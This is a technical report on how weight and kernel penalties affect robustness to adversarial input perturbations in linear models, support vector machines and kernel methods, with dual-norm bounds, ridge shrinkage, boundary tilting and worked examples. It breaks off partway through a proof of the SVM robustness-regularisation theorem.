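# Regularisation and robustness to input perturbations in linear models, support vector machines and kernel methods

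## Models, penalties and three ways to measure sensitivity

Regularisation is a family of techniques that make a machine-learning method favour simple functions over complicated ones that fit the training data slightly better. In a linear model, it usually penalises large weights. In a kernel method, which scores a new input by comparing it with the training examples, it penalises functions that vary sharply. These penalties were originally meant to stop models from fitting noise, but they may also defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a trained model give a wrong answer. A smooth function changes little when its input changes little, so these alterations should be less likely to change a smoother model's answer.

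This claim is made most explicitly in research on neural networks, usually in terms of the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of change in score to change in input over the whole domain. *LiST* (2026), a paper on training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, gives better and guaranteed robustness as the main reason for imposing the limit. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) also links robustness to a small constant, but adds that the margin, the gap between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival, must be large.

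That condition matters because rescaling can make a network smoother by the usual measure without making it harder to fool. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a network with constant 1 and, as *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out, exactly the same decision boundary. Experiments also provide evidence against the simple claim. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that smoother kernels gave lower robust accuracy on three of four image datasets. Linear models, support vector machines and kernel methods are useful for examining the claim because much of the reasoning has an exact form for these models.

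### Linear models and their penalties

A linear model computes a score

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the input as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is an offset. A regression model reports the score itself. A binary classifier, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, reports the sign of the score, and the set of inputs with f(x) = 0 is its decision boundary.

Training chooses w and b to minimise an objective with two parts, a loss that measures errors on the n training examples and a penalty:

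(1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ‖w‖₂².

Here ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the weight penalty. A larger λ shrinks the weights towards zero but worsens the fit to the training data. Three standard methods differ only in the loss.

Ridge regression uses the squared error (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². The lasso also uses the squared error but penalises the L1 norm ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) writes both with λ in front of the penalty, as this report does. Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−f(x))). This loss never reaches zero. If a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss, so without a penalty the weights have no finite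 optimum.

The soft-margin support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)), which is zero once an example lies on the correct side with a score of at least 1 in absolute value. Textbooks and software usually write its objective as

½‖w‖₂² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)),

with the multiplier on the loss instead of the penalty. Dividing by nC recovers the earlier form with λ = 1/(2nC), so a large C means weak regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, allow a general penalty in place of the squared norm, and prove that a norm penalty can be equivalent to training against bounded disturbances of the inputs.

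### Kernels

Kernel methods keep the penalty but do not require the score to be linear in x. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs. It is symmetric, and the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is nonnegative for all inputs xᵢ and real coefficients cᵢ. These properties guarantee that each input can be mapped to a feature vector, possibly with infinitely many components, so that k(x, x′) equals the inner product of the vectors for x and x′.

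Two kernels recur in work on robustness. With r for the ordinary distance between x and x′, they are

Gaussian: exp(−r²/2ℓ²)  and  Laplacian: exp(−r/ℓ).

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels both equal 1 for identical inputs and fall towards 0 as the inputs move apart, over a distance set by the lengthscale ℓ. When the distance r between the inputs is 2ℓ, both equal 0.135. They differ more near zero. At r = 0.1ℓ the Gaussian is 0.995 and the Laplacian is 0.905, because the Gaussian is flat at its peak and the Laplacian has a sharp point there. Both belong to the Matérn family, whose parameter ν sets how smooth the kernel is, with ν = ½ giving the Laplacian and ν → ∞ giving the Gaussian.

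A trained kernel machine has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ),

a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs. Training searches a much larger set of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) that the kernel generates, and minimises the same kind of objective as before with λ‖f‖² in place of λ‖w‖₂². The norm ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. The reason that a sum over training inputs is enough is the representer theorem, for which Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, give a short proof. Split any candidate function into a part built from kernels at the training inputs and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it cannot improve the fit, and it adds to the norm. The best function therefore has no such part.

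For a function of this form the squared norm is Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a work on matrix computations, describes it as a measure of roughness, and an example with two training points shows why. Suppose the function must equal +1 at x₁ and −1 at x₂, and write κ for k(x₁, x₂). The smallest squared norm that allows this is 2/(1 − κ), which grows as the two inputs become more similar. If the points are far apart, κ is near 0 and the squared norm is about 2. If they are close enough that κ = 0.9, which for a Gaussian kernel means 0.46 lengthscales apart, it is 20.

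More generally, a function with a small RKHS norm cannot change much between two inputs that are a short kernel distance apart. The kernel distance is the distance between the inputs' feature vectors, and it equals √(2(1 − k(x, x′))) when k(x, x) = 1. For the linear kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the RKHS norm is ‖w‖₂, so ridge regression without an offset is a special case of kernel ridge regression.

A kernel method has two controls over smoothness. The penalty λ acts on the norm of the learned function during training. The lengthscale ℓ, fixed before training, determines which functions have a small norm.

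Gaussian process regression treats the unknown function as a random draw and gives each prediction a mean and a variance. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that, with a zero prior mean, the mean prediction equals the kernel ridge regression solution with λ = σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs.

Notation in this literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. Kanagawa and colleagues average the loss over the training examples, as here, while *Make the most of what you have* sums it. Equivalent values of λ differ by a factor of n, so with 1,000 examples a λ of 0.001 under averaging matches a λ of 1 under summing. Notation for the kernel width is even less consistent. Yadav and colleagues call the lengthscale σ, which Gaussian process papers also use for noise, and use γ for an exponent on the distance. Kanagawa and colleagues use γ for a width, and much SVM software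 uses it for an inverse squared width.

| Symbol | In terms of λ and ℓ | A larger value means |
|---|---|---|
| λ with a summed loss | nλ | stronger penalty |
| C | 1/(2nλ) | weaker penalty |
| γ in exp(−γr²) | 1/(2ℓ²) | narrower kernel |
| γ in exp(−r²/γ²) | √2·ℓ | wider kernel |

For ℓ = 2, then, γ is 0.125 in one convention and 2.83 in the other.

### Output sensitivity, decision distance and robust accuracy

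"Robustness" can refer to at least three quantities. All of them involve a perturbation δ that an adversary adds to an input x, and a norm that measures the size of δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed.

Output sensitivity is the largest change in the score that a perturbation within the budget can cause, which is the maximum of |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Smoothness controls it directly, because a function with Lipschitz constant L has an output sensitivity of at most Lε at every x.

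Decision distance is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, which is how *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point. The distance depends on the slope of the score and on how far the score is from zero.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. An input the model misclassifies without any perturbation counts as a failure at every budget.

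For a linear model, all three measures have exact formulas. Kernel machines generally have no such formulas, because f is linear in the coefficients αᵢ but not in x, and finding the worst δ is a hard optimisation problem. Researchers therefore run an attack, which is a search for a damaging perturbation, and count how often it succeeds. An attack that misses some damaging perturbations overestimates robust accuracy. Yadav and colleagues ran two gradient-based attacks on each model and reported the lower of the two results, which reduces the overestimate but does not eliminate it.

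### The dual-norm rule

In a linear model the offset and the original input cancel, and the change in score is w·δ. Output sensitivity is therefore the same at every input, and the only question is how large w·δ can become. The answer is Hölder's inequality,

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p  where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

which also holds for the pairs (1, ∞) and (∞, 1). With ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, the score can move by at most ε‖w‖_q. The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual norm of ‖·‖_p.

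Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, list perturbations that reach the upper bound. Under an L2 limit, the adversary moves the input in the direction of w. Under an L∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single coordinate, the adversary changes every coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, which changes the output by ε times the sum of absolute weights. Under an L1 limit, which caps the total change, the adversary changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight. Output sensitivity therefore equals exactly ε times a norm of w: the L2 norm for L2 perturbations, the L1 norm for L∞ perturbations and the L∞ norm for L1 perturbations.

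The decision distance follows in one step. To reach the boundary from a point with score f(x), the adversary needs w·δ = −f(x), and by the same inequality this takes a perturbation of size at least |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the L2 case as a projection onto the boundary, δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², and the dual-norm version for other budgets. (The projection lands exactly on the boundary; their algorithm overshoots by 2% to get across.)

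Take w = (3, 4), a budget of 0.1 and an input with a score of 0.6.

| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of w | Worst perturbation | Change in score | Decision distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 5 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| L∞ | 7 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.086 |
| L1 | 4 | (0, 0.1) | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The perturbations in the table raise the score, and their negatives lower it by the same amount. With a budget of 0.1, an L∞ adversary can flip this input's class, but adversaries limited by the other two norms cannot. This is partly because the same budget allows larger perturbations under the L∞ norm. For example, the L∞ perturbation (0.1, 0.1) has an L2 length of 0.141. The difference is small with two inputs, but with the 784 pixels of a small digit image, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can have an L2 length of 28ε, and a weight vector with an L2 norm of 1 can have an L1 norm anywhere between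 1 and 28. A penalty that keeps the L2 norm of the weights small may therefore still let an L∞ adversary change the score considerably.

### How the three measures come apart

Dividing the weights and the offset in the example by 10 reduces the L2 output sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.05. It also reduces the input's score from 0.6 to 0.06, so the decision distance remains 0.06/0.5 = 0.12. Robust accuracy does not change either, because every input keeps its predicted class and its distance from the boundary. For a score with Lipschitz constant L, the decision distance is at least |f(x)|/L, so smoothing helps protect a decision only to the extent that it lowers L by a larger factor than it lowers the scores.

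With more than two classes, the model computes one score per class. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) distinguishes the class margin, which is the difference between one class's score and the highest score among the other classes, from the input margin, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

Measures that rely on a fixed confidence threshold have the same weakness as output sensitivity. Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, asked how many pixels an attacker must change to move a logistic regression's predicted probability from 0.05 to 0.95. This requires the score to change by 5.89 (the paper gives half that, 2.94). If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the score cannot change by more than the sum of the absolute weights, so a strong enough penalty makes the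 attack impossible. Smith and colleagues conclude that this "makes little sense" as a form of robustness. They replace the fixed thresholds with the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training scores, because these percentiles shrink along with the weights. Regularisation could still help under the corrected measure, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

Decision distance and robust accuracy can rank models differently as well, because decision distance is a length measured for each input, while robust accuracy counts the inputs that remain correctly classified at one budget. Suppose one model classifies four test inputs correctly with decision distances of 0.05, 0.05, 1 and 1, and a second does so with a distance of 0.2 for all four. The first has the larger average distance, 0.525 against 0.2. Which model has the higher robust accuracy depends on the budget. At ε = 0.1 the second does,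 with 100% against 50%, and at ε = 0.5 the first does, with 50% against zero.

Smoothing a classifier's score as far as possible makes it constant. A classifier that gives every input a score of 1 has an output sensitivity of zero and an infinite decision distance. On a test set with equal numbers of both classes, its robust accuracy is 50% at every perturbation budget.

### Other problems that go by the name of robustness

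All of these measures concern an adversary who changes the inputs to a trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this an evasion attack and places it at the deployment stage. In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or modifies training examples. For a linear model, evasion changes x but not w, while poisoning changes w. NIST also classifies attackers by what they know, and the worst-case quantities above correspond to a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model.

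A large statistical literature uses "robust" to mean resistant to bad training data, usually wrong labels and outliers, without assuming an adversary. The usual remedy is a loss that grows more slowly than the squared error, such as the Huber loss. This literature also uses the influence function, which measures how much an infinitesimal contamination of the data distribution shifts the result. Xu and colleagues cite proofs that many kernel classifiers, including SVMs, are robust in the sense that this function is finite, but these proofs place no lower limit on the decision distance at a test input. Learning theorists also use a notion of stability, which requires that deleting one training example barely changes the learned function.

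Training-time and test-time robustness are not always clearly distinct. Xu and colleagues perturb the training inputs, partly because they regard test samples as perturbed copies of training samples.

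## What a weight penalty does to a linear model

The effect of a weight penalty is easiest to see in ridge regression, because its weights have an exact formula. The penalty shortens the weight vector and usually changes its direction. A shorter vector makes the output less sensitive to input changes, but a classifier's decisions can become harder to flip only if its decision boundary changes.

### How ridge regression shrinks the weights

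Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the training outputs as a vector y, and leave out the offset. Ridge regression minimises

‖Xw − y‖₂² + λ‖w‖₂².

This version sums the squared errors, so its λ is n times the λ of the averaged objective. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The singular value decomposition X = UDVᵀ reduces the matrix inverse to ordinary division. The columns vⱼ of V are perpendicular directions in input space, the columns uⱼ of U are perpendicular unit vectors with one entry per training example, and the diagonal matrix D holds the singular values sⱼ. Each singular value measures how widely the training inputs spread along its direction. If the inputs have mean zero, their variance along vⱼ is sⱼ²/n.

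*Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the remaining algebra. Since XᵀX = VD²Vᵀ and VVᵀ = I, the matrix to invert is V(D² + λI)Vᵀ. The solution is therefore

w = V(D² + λI)⁻¹DUᵀy = Σⱼ [sⱼ/(sⱼ² + λ)] (uⱼ·y) vⱼ.

Without a penalty, the factor in square brackets is 1/sⱼ, which is very large for directions in which the data barely vary. Ridge regression multiplies each unpenalised component by sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ). A component with sⱼ² far above λ hardly changes, and one with sⱼ² far below λ almost disappears. *Fractional ridge regression* (2020) describes the result as the ordinary least-squares solution with each coefficient shrunk by a different amount.

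The directions vⱼ are perpendicular, so the squared norm of w is the sum of its squared components along them. Every nonzero component shrinks as λ rises. For example, 100 training examples with variance 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another give singular values of 10 and 1, and we assume that uⱼ·y = 5 for both.

| λ | Factor for s = 10 | Factor for s = 1 | Weights | L2 norm | Output sensitivity at L2 budget 0.1 |
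|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 | (0.50, 5.00) | 5.02 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.500 | (0.50, 2.50) | 2.55 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 | (0.25, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Logistic regression and SVMs have no such formula, but a larger penalty cannot lengthen their weights either. Let w₁ be the best weights at λ₁ and w₂ the best weights at a larger λ₂. Each minimises the objective at its own λ, so swapping in the other cannot lower that objective. Adding the two resulting inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(‖w₂‖₂² − ‖w₁‖₂²) ≤ 0, so w₂ is at most as long as w₁. Raising λ therefore never increases L2 output sensitivity in any of these models.

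### Why shrinkage alone protects no decision

As the earlier example with w = (3, 4) showed, dividing w and b by the same number lowers output sensitivity but leaves the decision distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ unchanged. Ridge regression can also lower sensitivity without increasing this distance. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) shows that if the columns of X are perpendicular and have unit length, so that every singular value is 1, ridge regression divides the least-squares weights by 1 + λ. At λ = 9, the weights and the output sensitivity fall to a tenth of their least-squares values. If the classifier has no offset, its boundary stays where it was. If it has an offset that isn't penalised, shrinking w alone moves the boundary parallel to itself, which increases the decision distance for one class and reduces it for the other.

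Small weights therefore have no merit in themselves. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argue that the norm matters only during training, because it changes the scale of the loss. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, work out the consequences. Let d(x) be the signed distance from x to the boundary, so that the score is ‖w‖₂d(x). The hinge loss on an example is then

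max(0, 1 − ‖w‖₂ y d(x)).

Suppose the norm is 100. An example only 0.01 from the boundary on the correct side has zero loss, so nearly all of the loss comes from misclassified examples. Training then places the boundary wherever it reduces those errors, even if it passes very close to the correctly classified examples. Now suppose the norm is 0.1. An example would have to be 10 units from the boundary on the correct side to have zero loss. If none is that far away, every example contributes 1 − 0.1·y d(x), and training reduces the total by increasing the average signed distance y d(x). Logistic regression behaves similarly at both extremes.

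With equally many examples in each class, this average distance has a simple form. If m₊ and m₋ are the class means and θ is the angle between w and m₊ − m₋, it equals

½‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ cos θ.

It is largest when θ = 0. The boundary is then parallel to that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) had earlier proposed an explanation of adversarial examples based on the angle θ, in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Real data vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In images of handwritten digits, for example, pixels near the border are almost always black. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction in which the data hardly vary, with little effect on how it classifies ordinary inputs. But an adversary can move an input in that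 direction, and the large weight turns a small movement into a large change in score.

Adding this weight tilts the boundary until it lies close to the data. If the data have no variance along a direction, tilting an upright boundary towards it by an angle φ multiplies every decision distance by cos φ and changes no prediction on the data. A tilt of 60 degrees halves the distances, and a tilt of 84 degrees cuts them to about a tenth. The result is nearly the same when the variance is small but not zero. Tanay and Griffin calculate an example with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees cuts the typical decision distance to about a sixth but changes the classification of only 0.2% of the inputs.

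This account competes with the view that linear models are vulnerable because many tiny changes add up in high dimensions. Tanay and Griffin tested that view by enlarging the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and training a linear SVM at each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both SVMs had a test error of 2.7%. The L2 perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the typical change per pixel stayed about the same. This is good evidence that high dimension alone does not make linear models vulnerable to L2 perturbations, but it is weaker evidence about L∞ perturbations, which have a different dual norm.

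Tanay and Griffin attribute tilting, which does not improve predictions, to overfitting. A boundary that cannot separate a few noisy examples in the main directions of the data may be able to separate them in a minor one. They built images that were random noise on the left and solid black or solid white on the right, depending on the class. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which made an error of 2.5% unavoidable. A regularised SVM had a training error of 2.2%, and its weight vector was 3 degrees from the difference of the class means. An SVM without regularisation fitted every training image, including the noise, but the angle was 87 degrees and barely visible perturbations were enough to make it misclassify images.

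The same pattern appeared with real digits. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on 3s and 7s at seven values of C from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The angle rose from 4 degrees under the strongest regularisation to 83 degrees when it was weak. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. As C rose to that value, the weights moved mainly into directions of high variance, and accuracy improved. From C = 0.1 upwards, directions of low variance became more prominent in the weights, training error approached zero and test error rose. Some of the tilt was useful, so a penalty that removed all of it would have reduced accuracy. The rest only fitted noise, and removing it would have improved accuracy and decision distance.

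In their 2018 article, Tanay and Griffin extended the experiment to every pair of digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 values of λ between 0.1 and 10⁷. Small penalties minimised the training error, intermediate penalties minimised the test error, and large penalties maximised the average distance to the boundary. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the two digits were to separate.

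An average distance does not determine how many images a model misclassifies under an attack of a given size. Galloway and colleagues measured this error rate for logistic regression on 3s and 7s. When the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range, their L2-penalised model had an error of 59%, against 99% for a published baseline. Its error on unaltered images was 4%, against the baseline's 1.6%. They started training from the difference between the average digits, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement, but a model trained from scratch with a much larger L2 penalty also did better than the baseline under attack, with an error of 64%.

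### A worked example

Suppose two equally common classes have means μ and −μ, with μ = (1, 0.1). Within each class the inputs are normally distributed with covariance Σ = diag(1, 0.01), so the features are independent and have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. On each feature the class means lie one standard deviation either side of zero, so a classifier using either feature alone could classify 84.1% of inputs correctly. But the class means are 2 apart on the first feature and only 0.2 apart on the second.

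Take the weights

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ

and no offset. Ridge regression on the labels ±1, with an averaged loss and unlimited data, gives (Σ + μμᵀ + λI)⁻¹μ, which is a positive multiple of the same vector and so has the same boundary.

For an input from the positive class, the score is normal with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The input is correctly classified if its score is above zero, which happens with probability Φ(w·μ/√(wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An adversary with an L2 budget of ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₂. Robust accuracy is therefore

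Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖₂)/√(wᵀΣw)),

a formula that Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, also derives. By symmetry, both formulas hold for the negative class too. With ε = 0.3, the steps are as follows.

| Step | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights w | (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10) | (1/2, 0.1/1.01) = (0.5, 0.099) |
| Norm ‖w‖₂ | √101 = 10.05 | √0.2598 = 0.510 |
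| Score at the class mean, w·μ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.0099 = 0.510 |
| Distance from the class mean to the boundary | 2/10.05 = 0.20 | 0.5099/0.5097 = 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the score | √(1 + 1) = 1.414 | √0.2501 = 0.500 |
| Clean accuracy | Φ(2/1.414) = 92.1% | Φ(0.510/0.500) = 84.6% |
| Largest drop in score, 0.3‖w‖₂ | 3.015 | 0.153 |
| Robust accuracy | Φ(−1.015/1.414) = 23.6% | Φ(0.357/0.500) = 76.2% |

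The penalty makes the norm about 20 times smaller but the score at the class mean only about four times smaller, so the distance grows fivefold. If training had divided both weights by 20, the distance would still be 0.20 and robust accuracy 23.6%.

Without a penalty, the two features contribute equally to the score at the class mean. This weighting is best on clean data, but an adversary with a budget of 0.3 can move the second feature from 0.1 to −0.2, beyond the mean of the opposite class. The penalty nearly removes this feature from the score. The model loses the accuracy that the feature added, but perturbing the feature now has little effect on the score.

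Most of the gain comes from a small penalty:

| λ | Angle between w and μ | Distance from the class mean | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79° | 0.20 | 92.1% | 23.6% |
| 0.01 | 73° | 0.29 | 91.0% | 48.6% |
| 0.1 | 39° | 0.78 | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| 0.4 | 13° | 0.98 | 84.9% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 5° | 1.00 | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| λ → ∞ | 0° | 1.005 | 84.4% | 76.1% |

Robust accuracy peaks near λ = 0.4 and then declines slightly, even though the distance from the class mean continues to grow. The peak is also the best that any classifier can achieve on this problem. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) proves that linear classifiers are optimal under attack for two normal distributions with equal covariances and opposite means. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*,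 restate the optimal weights as Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z is the shift within the budget that brings the two classes closest together, measured relative to their covariance. For an L2 budget, these weights are exactly (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, and Kumano gives the condition that fixes λ:

λ‖(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

Under the condition, the optimal penalty grows with the budget. In the example, the optimal λ is about 0.01 for a budget of 0.05, 0.40 for a budget of 0.3 and 1 for a budget of 0.51. At a budget of 0.05, robust accuracy is 85.5% without a penalty, 86.7% at λ = 0.01 and 83.4% at λ = 1, so the strongly penalised model is less robust than the unpenalised one.

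### What a very large penalty does

As λ grows, the variances in Σ become negligible compared with λ, and (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ approaches μ/λ. The weight vector shrinks towards zero, while its direction approaches that of μ, which is also the direction of the difference between the class means.

The same thing happens when ridge regression fits a finite training set with labels of ±1. As λ grows, the solution approaches Xᵀy/λ, where Xᵀy is the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. With n/2 examples in each class, Xᵀy equals (n/2)(m₊ − m₋). An SVM's weight vector can align exactly with m₊ − m₋ at a finite penalty. Once every training score is below 1 in absolute value, the hinge loss is 1 − yf(x) for every example, and with balanced classes the averaged objective has its minimum at w = (m₊ − m₋)/(4λ).

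With balanced classes, the SVM's offset cancels out of the average loss as long as every score stays below 1 in absolute value, so the data no longer determine exactly where the boundary should lie. Tanay and Griffin say this is why their most heavily regularised SVMs had very high training and test errors, for instance on 1s and 8s at λ = 10⁷. The weights pointed in the direction that maximises average distance, but the boundary was in the wrong place.

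Even with a well-placed boundary, aligning the weights with the class means can reduce accuracy too much. This alignment ignores the variances, so it can give a noisy feature too much weight and a precise one too little. If the example is changed to μ = (1, 0.5) and Σ = diag(4, 0.01), the second feature still has low variance, but its mean is now five standard deviations from zero. That mean also exceeds the budget of 0.3, so the adversary cannot cancel it.

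| | λ = 0 | λ → ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of w | (0.25, 50) | (1, 0.5) |
| Distance from the class mean | 0.505 | 1.118 |
| Clean accuracy | over 99.9% | 73.4% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.3 | 97.9% | 67.6% |

The average distance to the boundary more than doubles, yet robust accuracy falls by 30 percentage points. Inputs now vary so much along w that many lie on the wrong side of the boundary before any attack. Low variance alone is therefore a poor reason to remove a direction from the model. The choice depends on whether the class difference along that direction is large compared with the perturbation budget.

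A ridge penalty shrinks each direction by a factor that depends on s and λ but not on how well the direction predicts the output. *Local shrinkage rules, Levy processes, and regularized regression* (2010) reports a case in which this mattered for ordinary prediction. In synthetic data from a factor model, the component with the twelfth-largest variance was the most important for predicting the output, but ridge regression shrank its coefficient nearly to zero, even with λ chosen by cross-validation.

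### Why the scale of the inputs matters

The penalty's effect on direction also depends on the units of the inputs. Practitioners often rescale features to equal variance before training, and some whiten the data with a linear transformation that also removes correlations. After whitening, all the singular values are equal, so ridge regression shrinks the weight vector without changing its direction.

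In the first worked example, whitening divides the features by 1 and 0.1, which turns the class mean into (1, 1) and the covariance into the identity matrix. The penalised weights are (1, 1)/(1 + λ). In the original units they are (1, 10)/(1 + λ), which has the same direction as the unpenalised solution. Robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.3 in those units is 23.6% for every finite λ.

Tanay and Griffin saw a similar failure on 3s and 7s. They normalised each pixel, chose C for the best accuracy and obtained a test error of 1.2%. Mapped back to pixel space, the weight vector was 85.5 degrees from the difference of the class means, a greater tilt than any of their SVMs had shown on raw pixels. With whitening, the test error was 1.5% and the angle was 90 degrees to the precision reported. Perturbations of length around 10⁻¹⁸ were then enough to change the predictions, partly because whitening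 had magnified rounding errors in directions with no real variance. A minimum-variance threshold would have prevented this. Rounding errors do not explain the tilt after ordinary pixel normalisation. A penalty on rescaled features limits sensitivity to perturbations measured in the rescaled units, but an adversary who alters raw pixels is limited by the size of the change in the original units.

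## When penalising weights equals training against perturbations

The earlier examples applied a penalty, then measured what an adversary could do to the model. Researchers in robust optimisation, which seeks the decision with the best worst case over a stated set of possibilities, start with the adversary instead. They choose the weights that minimise the largest loss an adversary could cause by altering the training data within a fixed limit. In several cases, this worst-case loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus a multiple of a norm of the weights.

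### Least squares with an uncertain data matrix

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied least squares when the data are unknown but lie within a known distance of the measured values. In the simplest version, an adversary adds a matrix Δ to the matrix of training inputs X. The budget ρ limits the Frobenius norm of Δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With r = y − Xw for the residuals, the worst case is

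max ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂.

The left side cannot exceed the right because ‖Δw‖₂ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F‖w‖₂. The adversary reaches equality by moving each training input along w, in the direction that enlarges its residual, by a distance proportional to that residual. The examples that the model fits worst therefore move the farthest.

In the original theorem, the adversary can also alter the outputs. The penalty is then ρ√(‖w‖₂² + 1), according to the survey *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010). The extra 1 appears because the output enters the residual with a fixed coefficient of 1.

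Neither norm in this objective has a square, whereas ridge regression squares both. The two objectives still produce the same solutions, at different settings. Ridge regression with a summed loss has its minimum where Xᵀr = λw. The robust objective has its minimum where Xᵀr/‖r‖₂ = ρw/‖w‖₂, provided that r and w are not zero. A ridge solution is therefore also the robust solution for the budget

ρ = λ‖w‖₂/‖r‖₂.

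The earlier ridge example had 100 training examples, singular values of 10 and 1, and uⱼ·y = 5 for both directions. If the outputs are labels of ±1, then ‖y‖₂ = 10 and the budgets are as follows.

| λ | ‖w‖₂ | ‖r‖₂ | Matching budget ρ | Root-mean-square shift per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.55 | 7.50 | 0.34 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 8.99 | 2.84 | 0.284 |
| λ → ∞ | 0 | 10 | 5.02 | 0.502 |

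Raising λ a hundredfold raises the budget only about eightfold, and no λ corresponds to a budget above 5.02. Beyond that budget the best robust solution is w = 0, which ridge regression approaches but never reaches.

El Ghaoui and Lebret present their result as a rigorous way to set the regularisation parameter, since someone who knows how accurate the measurements are can choose ρ directly. But converting ρ to the ridge penalty λ requires the fitted weights and residuals.

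### The theorem for support vector machines

Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for the SVM. Their adversary adds δᵢ to the i-th training input, and one budget covers the whole training set: the sizes ‖δᵢ‖ may add up to at most c. Write ‖w‖* for the dual norm of the norm that measures the perturbations. If the training data are not separable, meaning that no linear classifier gets every example right, then for every w and b

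max Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)) = Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) + c‖w‖*.

The first half of the proof shows that the adversary cannot add more than c‖w‖* to the loss. By the dual-norm rule, a perturbation of size aᵢ lowers yᵢf(xᵢ) by at most aᵢ‖w‖*. The hinge loss rises by no more than yᵢf(xᵢ) falls, so the loss on that example rises by at most aᵢ‖w‖*. The shared budget limits the sum of the aᵢ to at most c, so the total loss rises by at most c‖w‖*.

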